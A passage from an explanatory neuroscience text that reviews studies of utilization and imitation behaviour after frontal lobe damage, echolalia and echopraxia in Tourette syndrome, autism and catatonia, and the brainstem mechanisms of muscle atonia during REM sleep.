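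Paralysed people can report what they are doing, but most of them can't produce the movement that the experimenters want to explain. A pattern of brain activity is output-null only if it leaves the muscles still, and researchers can't test this in someone whose muscles no longer respond to any pattern. They also can't find how strong the activity must be to cause movement. In the inner speech study, the fourth participant's brain activity was stronger when he tried to speak than when he imagined speaking, although he was equally silent in both cases. The difference therefore can't have come from feeling or hearing himself speak. But researchers can't tell from his results how much weaker than attempted speech the activity must be for a healthy person to stay silent.

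## What do patients with frontal lobe damage copy and use, and why?

Some people with frontal lobe damage copy gestures and use objects that nobody has asked them to touch. Neurologists have often treated this behaviour as the best evidence that healthy people suppress similar actions.

### Lhermitte's patients

The French neurologist François Lhermitte described the first of these patients in 1983. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) quotes his method. He moved objects about in view but away from the patient's hands, so that the patient would reach for them. Then, without giving any instructions, he showed the patient an everyday object, such as a glass, and brought it within reach of one hand. He assumed that a healthy person would ask what to do, but his patients used the object. Given a carafe of water and a glass, such a patient would competently pour some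 water and drink it, even though the occasion didn't call for it. Lhermitte called this utilization behaviour.

In 1986, Lhermitte and two colleagues described imitation behaviour, in which patients copied the examiner's gestures without being told to. They studied 40 patients with imitation behaviour, 35 with utilization behaviour and 50 other patients for comparison. Of the 29 patients with damage to a limited part of the frontal lobes, 96% had one or both behaviours. Scans of 26 of them showed damage in the lower half of the front part of one or both frontal lobes. The researchers considered imitation the first stage of utilization behaviour. The patients said they thought they had to imitate.

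Lhermitte also watched two patients, each with damage to one frontal lobe, in more complicated surroundings: a doctor's office, a lecture room, a car, a garden, an apartment and a gift shop (*Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II*, 1986). When he described his own home to them as a museum, they stared at the furniture and commented on each picture. He thought they behaved as though their surroundings contained an order to respond, and proposed calling this loss of independence environmental dependency syndrome.

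Other neurologists have since reported similar cases. Hoffmann and Bill described a former teacher who entered a lecture room with a board and pens and began to treat the doctors as his pupils. The room must have triggered his old habits, because nobody there was teaching for him to mirror. Another patient, a politician and amateur actor whose brain had lost oxygen during a cardiac arrest, took on a new social role whenever his circumstances changed.

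### A lost brake

Lhermitte built on the neurologist Derek Denny-Brown's idea that the back of the brain draws people towards things and the front makes them withdraw. He proposed that the parietal lobes link what a person sees to what she could do about it, and that the frontal lobes restrain these links. Frontal damage removes the restraint, so seeing a glass leads to drinking and seeing a salute leads to saluting. *Cognition behavior and the frontal lobes* gives a strong version of this theory, in which healthy people never show these signs without explicit instructions, and frontal patients show them because they have lost the normal inhibition.

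If the release theory is right, it supports the weakest step in the argument for a gate, which is that motor machinery tends to produce an action once something engages it. But the theory gives no special role to other people, since the same brake holds back both using objects and copying people, so it fits the general-control account better than the self-other account.

Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, gave a more detailed explanation based on a model by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice. In this model, seeing a useful object activates the learned routines that go with it, as scissors activate cutting. Routines inhibit one another, and the most active one is usually carried out. When that routine doesn't suit the situation, a supervisory system in the frontal lobes strengthens one routine or weakens another. Without this supervision, a patient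 who sees scissors will cut something unless another routine is more active.

Shallice and colleagues studied one patient with damage to the lower inner part of both frontal lobes. He used irrelevant objects most often in the brief intervals between tasks. During tasks, he used them more when he was listening and speaking than when the task occupied his eyes and hands. The model explains both results, because a routine for using an object is selected most easily when no other routine is competing for the hands.

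A later patient, F.K., showed a similar problem in a task that didn't involve using objects. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged the inner parts of his frontal lobes and his temporal lobes. According to *Constraints on task-based control of behaviour following frontal lobe damage*, when he had to search a display for a target after seeing an irrelevant cue, he often responded to the item that matched the cue, even though he could repeat the instructions correctly. He can't have misunderstood the task, so something must have gone wrong between knowing the instructions and following them.

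### How often patients use objects

Shallice and colleagues also criticized Lhermitte's method. A patient who is silently handed a glass by a doctor can reasonably assume that the doctor wants to see it used. They therefore distinguished induced use, which occurs only with Lhermitte's procedure, from incidental use, which occurs while the patient is doing something else and nobody has drawn attention to the objects. Their own patient used objects in both situations.

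Few other patients have done so. In 1996 Ennio De Renzi and his colleagues found utilization behaviour in only two of 52 patients with frontal damage. Jérémy Besnard and his colleagues then looked for a more sensitive test. In 2010 they examined 25 people with frontal damage, 10 with damage further back and 35 who were healthy. They used the two earlier methods and a new one, in which the person describes an everyday activity, such as making coffee, while the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects. The new method worked well. In 2011 Besnard, Allain and colleagues applied all three methods to 60 patients, 30 of them with frontal damage (*A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena*).

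Chapados and Petrides (2014), in *Utilization behavior after lesions restricted to the frontal cortex*, tested whether damage to the frontal cortex alone is enough to cause utilization behaviour. Nearly all their patients had had surgery for a tumour or epilepsy, and the damage extended no deeper than the white matter just below the cortex. The examiner placed six sets of objects in front of each person, one set at a time, and said nothing for 30 seconds. The table shows how many people used the objects in each study.

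| Study | How the objects appeared | Who used them |
|---|---|---|
| Besnard and colleagues | In view while the patient did something else | 0 of 30 frontal patients |
| Besnard and colleagues | By Lhermitte's method | 3 of 30 frontal patients |
| Besnard and colleagues | Uncovered while the patient described an activity | 12 of 30 frontal patients |
| Chapados and Petrides | In front of the person for 30 seconds | 1 of 20 frontal patients, 1 of 16 temporal lobe patients, 1 of 20 healthy people |

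The healthy person in the last row had taken a tissue from the desk, wiped the laptop screen and thrown the tissue away, without using any of the test objects. In a patient, this might have looked like a symptom. Many people also handled the objects without using them, including 40% of the healthy group. Most often they picked up the pen or the paper and put it down a few seconds later, when they noticed that nobody wanted them to do anything.

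These results are hard to reconcile with Lhermitte's 96%. His figure covers imitation, which the surgical study didn't test, as well as object use, and he may have included many patients because they already showed one of the signs. Timing could also matter. *Frontal cortical lesions and their effect on the control of memory retrieval* (Chapados Noreau, 2014), the thesis that contains the surgical study, reports that some of Lhermitte's patients lost the signs as they recovered. Swelling after an operation or injury can disturb a much larger area than the permanent damage. The patients in the surgical study were tested almost eight years after the damage on average, so it can't rule out that frontal damage causes utilization behaviour for a few weeks.

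Besnard's new method probably works because describing an activity prepares a person to do it, as ideomotor theory predicts. Besnard's team called this "double activation" because the description and the object both activate the action. It resembles the two-cell example, in which a weak copy of a movement stayed below the threshold until something else added to it. If this explanation is right, many frontal patients might be close to acting on what they see without usually doing it. But someone explaining how to make coffee might also reasonably pick up a cup that appears in order to demonstrate.

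### Did the patients think they were meant to copy?

The patients may simply be misjudging what the examiner wants, with no failure of inhibition. Besnard and colleagues call this the social hypothesis. In a neurological examination, the doctor asks the patient to touch her nose, repeat words and copy hand positions, and then the doctor salutes without explanation. A healthy person guesses that she needn't respond, or asks. A patient who is worse at working out other people's intentions may decide that she is meant to copy the salute too.

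Several findings support the social hypothesis. Patients said they thought they had to imitate. After Lhermitte told his two patients that the place was a museum, they looked at his pictures as if they were in one. When the examiner drew no attention to the objects, none of Besnard's patients used them, as one would expect if they were responding to an apparent request. Besnard and colleagues also found that patients who copied or used objects did no worse on tests of executive function (planning and self-control), except that they took longer on the Stroop task. If they had lost a general brake, they should have done worse on most of these tests. The social hypothesis can also account for patients copying gestures that aren't habits, which is hard to explain with a model in which familiar objects set off well-practised routines.

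The patients' own explanations are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Patients with utilization behaviour typically say they wanted to do what they did. Chris Frith and his colleagues explain this as patients losing awareness of their goals. People usually notice an unwanted action because it conflicts with what they intended. If a patient has no clear intention, nothing conflicts with the action, so she accepts it as her own. "I thought I had to" might then be a reason she came up with afterwards for a movement that began without one.

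Hurley's model makes a similar prediction. If an action counts as one's own whenever the brain doesn't inhibit it, a patient who fails to inhibit a copied salute should feel that she meant to salute. But people with anarchic hand syndrome, whose hand grasps and uses things against their will, also fail to inhibit the movement, yet they insist that the hand is moving by itself. So the absence of inhibition can't be the only thing that makes an action feel like one's own.

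Telling patients to stop is a better way to choose between the two explanations. Someone who has misunderstood what the examiner wants should stop and not start again, while someone who can't inhibit copying should have trouble stopping. In *Executive and social-cognitive determinants of environmental dependency syndrome in behavioural frontotemporal dementia*, Flanagan, Lagarde and colleagues examined the records of 32 patients who had taken such a test. The patients had a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes and changes personality and social behaviour. A clinician clapped, slapped both thighs and gave a military salute, without comment. If the patient copied, the clinician told them not to and repeated the gestures.

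Thirteen of the 32 patients copied, and all 13 stopped when the clinician told them to. Five didn't start again, as the social hypothesis predicts, but eight did after a short interval. Those eight could still suppress copying when told to, but they seem to have been unable to keep doing so without a reminder, much as F.K. knew his instructions but didn't always follow them. Some patients might have forgotten the instruction, since the researchers had included people with memory problems.

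Flanagan and colleagues also tested whether executive scores or social scores predicted imitation. For the social score, patients read stories about a faux pas and judged whether the character had meant to offend and how the other person felt. This was the only social score among the 12 entered into a statistical model, which retained it and four others. The researchers concluded that poor control and poor understanding of intentions both contribute to imitation. Two earlier studies by Besnard's team had found no link between these signs and understanding other minds, but only a handful of their patients showed the signs or had trouble understanding minds.

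The new result is also fragile. Twelve possible predictors are a lot for 32 patients, and the directions of the effects don't fit the conclusion well. In one test, patients had to discover a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Completing more rules indicates better control and sticking to an old rule indicates worse control, but in the published model both shifted the imitation score in the same direction, so one of them must contradict the explanation. As the researchers describe the scoring, a higher score means less imitation. Unless they reversed it before the analysis, patients who understood the stories better imitated more, the opposite of what the social hypothesis predicts.

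The clinicians had also asked these patients to copy gestures and repeat words earlier in the examination, so copying the next gesture may have seemed the obvious thing to do. This supports the social hypothesis about why the patients copied in the clinic, but it also gives reason to doubt that they would copy at home.

Both explanations may be partly right. Misjudging the examiner doesn't by itself explain why the patient copies, since she could answer a salute by saying hello. Seeing the salute might prompt her to salute, and poor judgement might mean that she sees no reason not to. Lhermitte's group suggested something similar when they wrote that the signs also required a loss of intellectual control.

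### Copying people and using things

If one mechanism restrained both imitation and object use, patients who lost it should tend to show both signs. This can be tested in dementia, where the signs are more common than after limited damage. Of the 32 patients in Flanagan's study, 13 imitated, five used objects and three did both, close to the two or so expected if the signs were unrelated (13 × 5 ÷ 32). Two patients used objects without imitating, which also contradicts the idea that imitation is always an earlier stage. But five object users is a small number from which to conclude that the signs are unrelated.

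Julien Lagarde and colleagues, in *The clinical and anatomical heterogeneity of environmental dependency phenomena* (2013), tested 18 patients with the same dementia and 21 with progressive supranuclear palsy, a degenerative disease that disrupts the connections between the frontal lobes and structures deep in the brain. Thirty-four of the 39 copied gestures or grasped things automatically, but only two used objects. Patients who grasped more did worse on every executive test except the Stroop task, while imitation was unrelated to performance on these tests. Grasping was associated with tissue loss in the right superior frontal gyrus, on the upper part of the frontal lobe, and in parts of both temporal lobes. Imitation was associated with tissue loss in the left medial frontal gyrus, the right insula (a fold of cortex under the frontal and temporal lobes) and the left precuneus, on the inner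 surface of the parietal lobe.

This is some of the best clinical evidence that copying other people depends on partly separate mechanisms. It conflicts with Flanagan's finding that executive scores predict imitation, although Lagarde worked on both studies and the methods were similar. Estimates of how often patients copy people or use objects vary even more. In Flanagan's study, 16% of patients with frontotemporal dementia used objects incidentally. Other researchers have found rates between 58% and 70%, perhaps because their patients were at a later stage of the disease. Anjan Ghosh's group saw copying and object use only in frontotemporal dementia and never in Alzheimer's disease, but an earlier team saw no utilization behaviour in either.

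### Frontal patients in the finger task

The clinical tests leave patients to guess what the examiner wants, but in the finger task they know to follow the number and ignore the hand. In 2003, Marcel Brass and his colleagues found that patients with frontal damage had more difficulty than other people in resisting the movement on the screen. This difficulty seemed to be separate from difficulty with the Stroop task. Misunderstanding can't easily explain the result, which shows that frontal damage can impair control over copying even when the instructions are clear. But a slower response or an occasional wrong finger is very different from returning a salute, and patients with frontal damage may have both problems for different reasons.

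Schroeter, Ettrich and colleagues (2007), in *Diffuse axonal injury due to traumatic brain injury alters inhibition of imitative response tendencies*, tested people several years after head injuries that had damaged the long fibres connecting brain regions. On average, these patients resisted imitation better than healthy people and performed normally on the Stroop task. Within the group, however, those with longer memory loss after the injury had more trouble with the finger task. The average result is odd if injury mainly weakens restraint. The injury may have weakened the links between seeing a movement and making it, leaving less to resist.

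### Damage in many places

The signs also follow damage outside the frontal lobes, which Lhermitte's theory would not lead one to expect. Paul Eslinger and his colleagues described a patient who used objects after a stroke in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain (*"Frontal lobe" utilization behavior associated with paramedian thalamic infarction* (1991)). Other patients had damage to the caudate nucleus, another deep structure, to the white matter under the frontal cortex, or to the supplementary motor area, which helps people begin movements of their own accord. Iaccarino and colleagues list 17 regions or groups of regions in the published cases. Eighteen patients with major depression on a psychiatric ward also copied others or used objects, with no reported lesion.

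One explanation is that the frontal cortex restrains actions through a circuit that includes the thalamus and caudate nucleus, so damage anywhere in it has the same result. Chapados Noreau's review of the cases supports this. She found that patients who used objects after frontal damage always had damage below the cortex as well, and that the longest-lasting cases usually involved very large injuries or damage to the deep structures. Gary Goldberg proposed another explanation, in which an inner system, including the supplementary motor area, produces actions that people start themselves, while an outer system responds to their surroundings. Damage to the inner system would leave the outer one controlling behavior. Patients would then use objects because they had lost their own plans, and the explanation would not require a mechanism that restrains actions.

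The variety of lesion sites makes it hard to infer a dedicated process for resisting imitation. If damage to one place can disturb a distant one, a lesion doesn't reveal where the process happens. Damage large enough to cause these signs usually impairs other abilities too, including understanding what people want. Spengler's lesion study, which linked trouble resisting imitation to trouble understanding other minds, has the same limitation. The separation account also remains possible. It predicts that damage to control regions alone should cause little copying, and damage restricted to the frontal cortex did cause little object use. But nobody tested imitation in those patients, and the account's predictions are clearest for imitation.

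Patients who copied people but handled objects and arrows normally would be good evidence for dedicated machinery, especially if other patients showed the reverse. The dementia studies come close, but they lack a conflict task that involves no other person and is as hard to resist as copying gestures. Researchers could test the same patients with gestures, objects and arrows soon after an injury and again a year later, telling them exactly what to do each time. If a patient still copied only people, neither a general failure of control nor a misunderstanding could easily explain it.

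## Are echopraxia and echolalia failures of the same restraint?

Some people without any known brain injury also copy others without meaning to. Doctors call this involuntary copying echopraxia when it involves movements and echolalia when it involves speech, and they use "echophenomena" for both. It occurs in Tourette syndrome, autism and catatonia, among other conditions. Small children echo a great deal, and *The pathophysiology of echopraxia/echolalia* (2012) describes their echoing as an essential part of social learning, but a possible sign of brain dysfunction if it persists or returns after a certain age.

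All these people may lack the restraint that patients with frontal lobe damage seem to have lost when they return a doctor's salute. If so, the copying should look much the same in each condition, start in similar circumstances and respond to similar treatment.

### Tourette syndrome

People with Tourette syndrome have tics, which are sudden, brief, repeated movements or sounds such as blinking, shrugging or throat clearing. Sambrani, Jakubovski and Müller-Vahl (2016), in *New Insights into Clinical Characteristics of Gilles de la Tourette Syndrome*, analysed interviews with 1,032 people with tic disorders, nearly all of whom had Tourette syndrome. Of all those interviewed, 28.1% said they had experienced echolalia at some point, and 23.1% echopraxia. Those who echoed had more severe tics on average.

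Interviews pick up only the copying that people notice. For the doctoral thesis *Verhaltens- und neurophysiologische Untersuchungen zu Echophänomenen und Tics* (2010), Paszek filmed 12 patients and 12 healthy people while they watched 60 short video clips. Each clip showed a stranger making one movement of the face, head or shoulders. Half the movements were tics and half were ordinary movements by healthy people. After each clip, the participants pressed a button to say whether they had ever made that movement themselves. Nobody asked them to copy it. Two raters, who didn't know which clip was playing, noted every relevant movement. A movement counted as an echo if it was the same type as the one in the clip and came within eight seconds.

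Someone who blinks every few seconds will often blink just after seeing another person blink, without copying anyone. To allow for this, Paszek shuffled the order of the clips 1,000 times and counted how many matches each shuffled order would have produced. She classed a person as an echoer only if the real number of matches was higher than in 95% of the shuffles.

| How the raters counted | Matches per patient | Matches per healthy person | Patients who echoed more than chance |
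|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, 11 broad types of movement, only tics counted in patients | 25.5 | 2.0 | 6 of 12 |
| Rater 2, 11 broad types, all movements counted | 39.8 | 4.6 | 5 of 12 |
| Rater 2, 34 narrow types, all movements counted | 17.6 | 1.6 | 9 of 12 |

None of the healthy people echoed more often than chance would predict, but they also moved far less than the patients. By the second rater's broad count, each patient made about 390 movements and each healthy person about 84. About 10% of the patients' movements matched the clip, compared with about 5% of the healthy people's, so much of the gap in the table comes from how much the patients moved. The healthy people moved so little that the shuffling test could easily have missed occasional copying. The evidence that some patients echo is good, because their matches beat their own chance level, but the experiment probably exaggerates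 how much they differ from other people.

### Is the mirror system overactive?

One explanation for echoing in Tourette syndrome is that patients' mirror system responds too strongly, so that seeing a movement creates an unusually strong tendency to make it. The other is that the tendency is normal but the restraint is weak. Weiblen, Robert and colleagues (2023), in *Neural, physiological and behavioural correlates of empathy for pain in Tourette syndrome*, looked for signs of an overactive mirror system in 21 patients and 25 healthy people.

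Weiblen and colleagues first measured echoing with six clips, each shown five times. The patients echoed more often than the healthy people, by over one standard deviation. Every patient made at least some matching movements, and healthy people echoed too, but the counts included any matches that happened by chance.

The participants then looked at photographs of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations while electrodes on the scalp recorded the mu rhythm, a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second. It weakens over the areas that control movement and touch when people move or watch others move, so many researchers treat the weakening as a sign of mirror activity. If the patients' mirror system were overactive, the rhythm should have weakened more than usual. In healthy people it weakened more for painful scenes than for harmless ones, at least when they believed that the person in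 the photograph had normal sensitivity to pain. The patients showed no clear difference between the scenes, although they rated the pain much as the healthy people did. People who echoed more did not have stronger brain responses.

This finding counts against a generally overactive mirror system, but only indirectly. The patients echoed moving faces, while the electrodes recorded their response to still photographs of hands and feet. A person could react normally to someone else's pain and still have an unusually strong urge to copy a wink.

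Reaction times are a more direct test. In *Imitation in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome*, Jonas, Thomalla and colleagues (2010) had 11 unmedicated patients respond to a tone while watching either a finger or a dot move. According to Weiblen and colleagues, a conflicting movement slowed patients and healthy people about equally. Paszek, however, takes the same experiment as evidence that patients are more inclined to imitate, because they took longer to make a movement that differed from the one they saw. The patients may have had some extra difficulty with fingers than with dots, which would explain the disagreement.

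*Imitation inhibition in children with Tourette syndrome*, by Brandt, Moczydlowski and colleagues, reports less interference from seen movements in 15 patients aged 7 to 12 than in 15 healthy children. The patients were 60 ms slower when the movement on the screen conflicted with the one they had to make, compared with 119 ms for the healthy children. They were also slower overall and made about as many errors. Brandt and colleagues suggest that the patients compensate for a stronger urge to imitate by holding all their responses back a little. A simpler possibility is that the influence of a seen movement fades with time, so people who respond slowly for any reason may be less affected by it. The interference was also about as large for a moving dot as for a moving finger, so whatever reduced it in the patients was not specific to copying people.

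Weiblen and colleagues suggest that the patients fail to inhibit imitation when it serves no purpose. That fits the results with the video clips, but imitation serves no purpose in the finger task either, and there the patients do about as well as other people. The kind of movement may better explain the difference between the two tasks. Tics mostly involve the face, as did most of the movements in the clips, while lifting a finger is probably not part of most patients' tics.

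### How a copied act could become a tic

Kurvits, Martino and Ganos (2020), in *Clinical Features That Evoke the Concept of Disinhibition in Tourette Syndrome*, describe simple tics as resembling fragments of normal voluntary movement. Even specialists find it hard to recognise a tic in isolation. When Paszek showed two experts single movements, they correctly judged whether each was a tic 46% and 81% of the time. With 20-second clips, they scored 73% and 96%, probably because patients repeat their movements so often.

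On one theory, tics are ordinary movements that the brain releases at the wrong time. Cells deep in the brain normally inhibit the thalamus, which excites the parts of the cortex involved in movement. If a cluster of cells in the striatum becomes overactive, it silences those inhibitory cells. The thalamus then excites the cortex, and the person blinks or shrugs.

Another theory is that tics are partly learned. Most patients feel an uncomfortable urge before a tic. They can usually hold the tic back for a while, as 85.4% of Sambrani's patients said they could, but the urge may grow, and it may ease once they give in. That relief could reward the tic and make it more likely to recur. The two theories are compatible, since a movement might first happen because restraint is weak and then become a habit because it brings relief.

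A copied movement could enter this repertoire in the same way. Patients sometimes report picking up tics from other patients, and old tics return more easily than new ones appear. If a tic is always close to happening, seeing someone else make the same movement may be enough to set it off. In Paszek's experiment, 81% of the patients' echoes were tics they already had, but this evidence is weakened because the figure comes from the rater who counted only movements that looked like tics. The patients also echoed ordinary movements as often as other people's tics, so they weren't responding specifically to tics.

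In *Cognitive Tic-Like Phenomena in Gilles de la Tourette Syndrome* (Janik, Dunalska and colleagues, 2021), 34 of 227 patients had at some point experienced sudden, unwanted thoughts in which obscene or echoed words repeated. All of these thoughts corresponded to vocal tics. The same kind of echo can apparently occur with or without speech, so whatever starts it is not enough to make a person say it aloud.

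Paszek also made healthy people echo more by applying repeated magnetic pulses over the supplementary motor area, which other studies had found to be overactive in Tourette syndrome. Fifteen people received five pulses per second, which tends to make the cortex more active, and then copied the clips more often than before. Another fifteen received one pulse per second, which tends to make it less active, and their copying did not change. Paszek concluded that activity in this area drives echoes rather than holding them back. However, some patients with damage there use whatever objects are in reach. If both too much activity and damage can make people respond to their surroundings, the area can't simply drive these responses or simply restrain them.

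### Autism and the broken mirror

Many autistic people repeat what others say, yet many also do badly when researchers ask them to imitate. The broken mirror theory attributes the difficulty with imitation to a poorly working mirror system, which would make it hard to convert a seen action into the commands for making it. The same fault would also make it harder to work out the intentions and feelings behind what others do.

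Echolalia is hard for the theory to explain, because a child who repeats a sentence exactly has converted heard speech into her own. The theory's defenders could answer that speech and gesture use different links, but the evidence on gestures is also mixed.

Press, Richardson and Bird (2010), in *Intact imitation of emotional facial actions in autism spectrum conditions*, point out that the usual tests of imitation require much more than a working mirror system. The experimenter performs an action and says "do this", and the participant has to guess which features matter. An autistic person might fail because she misreads what the experimenter wants, is paying attention to something else, or has general problems with movement. Kapp (2025), in *Sensory–movement underpinnings of lifelong neurodivergence*, cites an estimate that about 90% of autistic people have movement difficulties that affect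 their lives.

Other evidence for the theory came from experiments in which people watched faces. Most people's smiling muscles become slightly active when they see a smile, but autistic participants' muscles responded less, and so did motor regions of their brains. Autistic people tend to look at faces less, though, which could also explain the weaker responses.

Press and colleagues therefore gave 14 autistic and 14 other adults a task that required them to watch. Participants saw half of a face, either the eyes or the mouth. In one block they had to raise their eyebrows as soon as the face moved, whether its eyebrows went up or down. In other blocks they had to lower their eyebrows, or open or close their mouths. Sensors on their faces timed the movement. Both groups were faster when their own movement matched the one they saw, and the size of this effect did not differ between them. With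 groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, but earlier experiments with hand and arm movements had also found at least ordinary automatic imitation in autistic people.

Stephanie Spengler, Geoffrey Bird and Marcel Brass went further in 2010 and reported too much imitation in autistic people. According to Brandt and colleagues, the autistic participants made more errors than other people when the hand on the screen made a conflicting movement, as patients with frontal damage had done. Spengler's team linked this excess to difficulty in understanding other minds, a link that Brass's version of the self-other account would predict.

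The two 2010 results may not conflict. In the facial task, people knew in advance which movement to make, so they hardly ever made the wrong one. In the finger task they had to choose, and someone with poor general control would copy more by mistake even if her urge to copy were ordinary. Neither result shows that the mirror system fails to link seeing with doing.

The broken mirror theory has lost support for these reasons, but *The Long and Winding Road to Understanding Autism* still presents a disrupted mirror system as a hypothesis about why social understanding can take autistic people more effort.

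### When repeating is a way of speaking

Psychologists once treated echolalia as meaningless, or as a way for children to stimulate themselves. McFayden, Kennison and Bowers (2022), in *Echolalia from a transdiagnostic perspective*, argue that it is usually better understood as communication. Most children repeat speech a lot between the ages of one and four. Repeating helps them practise sounds, pick up words and grammar, and learn to take turns, and they do it less as they master language.

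Nobody knows what share of autistic people in general produce repetitive speech. Estimates for autistic children range from 75% to 100%, but they come mostly from children with little speech of their own. Recent studies have found no clear relationship between echolalia and the severity of autism.

When a parent asks, "Do you want some juice?", a child may reply, "Do you want some juice?" She may mean yes but not yet be able to build a sentence that says so. If she adapts the phrase to "want some juice", researchers call it mitigated echolalia, and some see it as a step towards making her own sentences. She may also repeat the whole question the next morning when she is thirsty. This delayed echolalia is the hardest kind to explain as a failure of restraint, because she hasn't just heard a sentence that she needs to hold back. She has stored the question and retrieved it for a purpose.

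Communication doesn't explain every echo. McFayden and colleagues note that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, sometimes echo remarks addressed to someone else, which looks like weak restraint. Others repeat a question in shortened form, apparently to keep it in mind while they work out what it means. Healthy adults can echo when they are tired or inattentive. Observers have to interpret what an echo is for, and an involuntary echo could still be useful. But if a child is using echoes to speak, training her only to stop would remove a means of communication. McFayden and colleagues recommend building on the echoes to make them more effective.

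### Catatonia

Catatonia is a disturbance of movement and responsiveness that can accompany severe depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, autism and many physical illnesses. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, requires at least three of 12 signs for a diagnosis, and the 12 include echolalia and echopraxia. An examiner may test for echopraxia by scratching her head in an exaggerated way and watching whether the patient does the same.

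Several other signs of catatonia are close to the opposite of copying. Patients may be mute or motionless, hold a strange posture for a long time, or keep an arm wherever the examiner puts it. Some show negativism, resisting instructions or not responding to them. These signs are more common than echoing, and a patient can have catatonia without ever echoing.

A lack of restraint alone doesn't explain why a patient repeats a question but won't answer it. Her brain may restrain her own actions too much and copied ones too little, which the self-other account might allow. Or she may be unable to start actions of her own, as Gary Goldberg proposed for patients who use objects, so that nothing competes with the actions prompted by what she sees or hears.

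Lorazepam, a sedative, often relieves catatonia, sometimes within minutes of an injection, and doctors use a test dose to help confirm the diagnosis. Electroconvulsive therapy often helps patients who don't respond to the drug. Lorazepam strengthens the effect of GABA, the main chemical that brain cells use to inhibit one another, so it is surprising that it gets motionless people moving. One possible reason is that some inhibitory cells inhibit other inhibitory cells, as in the circuit that may release tics, so more inhibition at one point means less at the next.

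Catatonia's response to lorazepam suggests a fault in the balance of inhibition, perhaps in the loops between the frontal cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. It doesn't locate the fault, because lorazepam strengthens the effect of GABA, which acts almost everywhere in the brain. Most studies of lorazepam had no placebo group, and the drug's benefit is less clear in people who have had schizophrenia and catatonia for years. An overall improvement in catatonia also doesn't show that lorazepam acts directly on the copying of speech or movement.

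### One behaviour, several causes

| | Tourette syndrome | Autism | Catatonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people copy | Words and brief movements | Mostly speech, at once or much later | An examiner's words and gestures |
| How often | About a quarter of clinic patients report it, and filming finds more | Most children with little speech, but unknown overall | Less often than they are mute or motionless |
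| What sets it off | Seeing or hearing an act, perhaps especially one that is already a tic | Being spoken to, or needing a phrase | Seeing or hearing someone else while doing little of their own accord |
| What reduces it | For tics in general, brief effort or drugs that block dopamine | Learning more flexible language | Lorazepam or electroconvulsive therapy, for catatonia as a whole |

One weakened restraint doesn't explain all these cases well. Someone with Tourette syndrome can often hold a tic back for a time and resists imitation about normally in the finger task. An autistic child may repeat a sentence from yesterday because it says what she wants. A person with catatonia may copy a gesture when she can't produce one of her own. Treatments also differ, since dopamine-blocking drugs reduce tics but can make catatonia worse. Doctors need to be careful when they attribute an echo to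 a condition. An autistic person can develop catatonia, and an examiner who doesn't know how she usually speaks might mistake her ordinary echolalia for a sign of it.

The same behaviour can have different causes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a person copies a movement whenever the push towards it exceeds the restraint on it by at least 4. Normally the push is 5 and the restraint is 3, so she stays still. She copies if the push rises to 7 or if the restraint falls to 1. She also copies if the movement is a tic that already adds a push of 2, even though her response to other people and her restraint are both normal. An observer would see the same gesture each time, and would also see it if she copied on purpose without any of these changes.

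The three conditions could still share part of a circuit. The evidence on Tourette syndrome and the response to lorazepam both make the loops through the deep structures plausible candidates, and frontal damage can also disturb those loops. But the conditions could involve the same circuit without having the same fault. Because these loops help select all kinds of action, their involvement would favour the general-control account over the self-other account.

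Catatonia may offer the best chance to test this, because it can change quickly. Researchers could film patients watching Paszek's clips before and after lorazepam, and use her shuffling method to separate copying from coincidence. If patients stopped copying as soon as they could speak and move for themselves, a lack of competing actions would be a good explanation. If they kept copying after that, something more specific to imitation would have to be wrong.

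## How does the sleeping brain keep dreams from being acted out?

Someone who dreams of running from a dog may experience the running vividly while her legs stay still. Most vivid dreams come during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when the brain is about as active as in waking life but most muscles go limp. Researchers call this near-paralysis REM atonia. It is the clearest known mechanism that keeps simulated actions from being carried out, because researchers know roughly which cells produce it and what happens when those cells fail.

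### From the brainstem to the muscles

*REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* (Schenck and Mahowald, 2002) explains that atonia, the limpness of muscles in REM sleep, is an active process in which inhibitory signals to the spinal cord overpower excitatory ones that continue to arrive.

The process begins in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem, in a small region called the sublaterodorsal nucleus in rats and the subcoeruleus in humans. *From mechanisms to future therapy* (Stefani, Antelmi and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. During REM sleep, cells in this region release glutamate, which excites cells lower in the brainstem, in the ventromedial medulla. These cells release two inhibitory chemicals, glycine and GABA, onto the motor neurons, the nerve cells that make muscles contract. Most of the evidence comes from rodents, but strokes and inflammation in the matching human regions can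 make people act out their dreams.

Michael Chase's group measured the effect in cats by recording from inside single motor neurons. A resting nerve cell has a negative internal voltage and fires only if that voltage rises far enough, so a more negative cell is harder to fire. The table gives the average voltages from *Contribution of Neurochemical Inputs to the Decrease of Motoneuron Excitability*, a systematic review. Strychnine is a poison that blocks glycine.

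| | Non-REM sleep | REM sleep | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without strychnine | −57.4 mV | −66.5 mV | 9.1 mV |
| With strychnine | −55.6 mV | −56.9 mV | 1.3 mV |

Blocking glycine with strychnine removed most of the fall, so glycine accounts for roughly 85% of it. It also took about 60% more current to fire one of these cells in REM sleep than in non-REM sleep, and strychnine eliminated that difference. But to restore tone to the jaw muscles, experimenters had to block glycine and two types of GABA receptor together, according to *Rapid eye movement sleep behaviour disorder*, a 2022 review.

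Researchers have disagreed about whether the inhibitory cells are in the medulla or the spinal cord. Valencia Garcia, Brischoux and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial medulla inhibitory neuron inactivation induces REM sleep without atonia*, deprived rats of REM sleep, let them catch up, and then looked for cells that had recently been active. One part of the medulla had about 80 active glycine cells per rat, compared with about 8 in rats that had walked on a treadmill. In the spinal cord, the treadmill rats had many more than the rats that had caught up on REM sleep. The researchers then used a virus to stop the medulla cells from releasing glycine and GABA in seven rats. A month later, these rats moved violently during REM sleep, but the time they spent awake or in non-REM sleep had not clearly changed.

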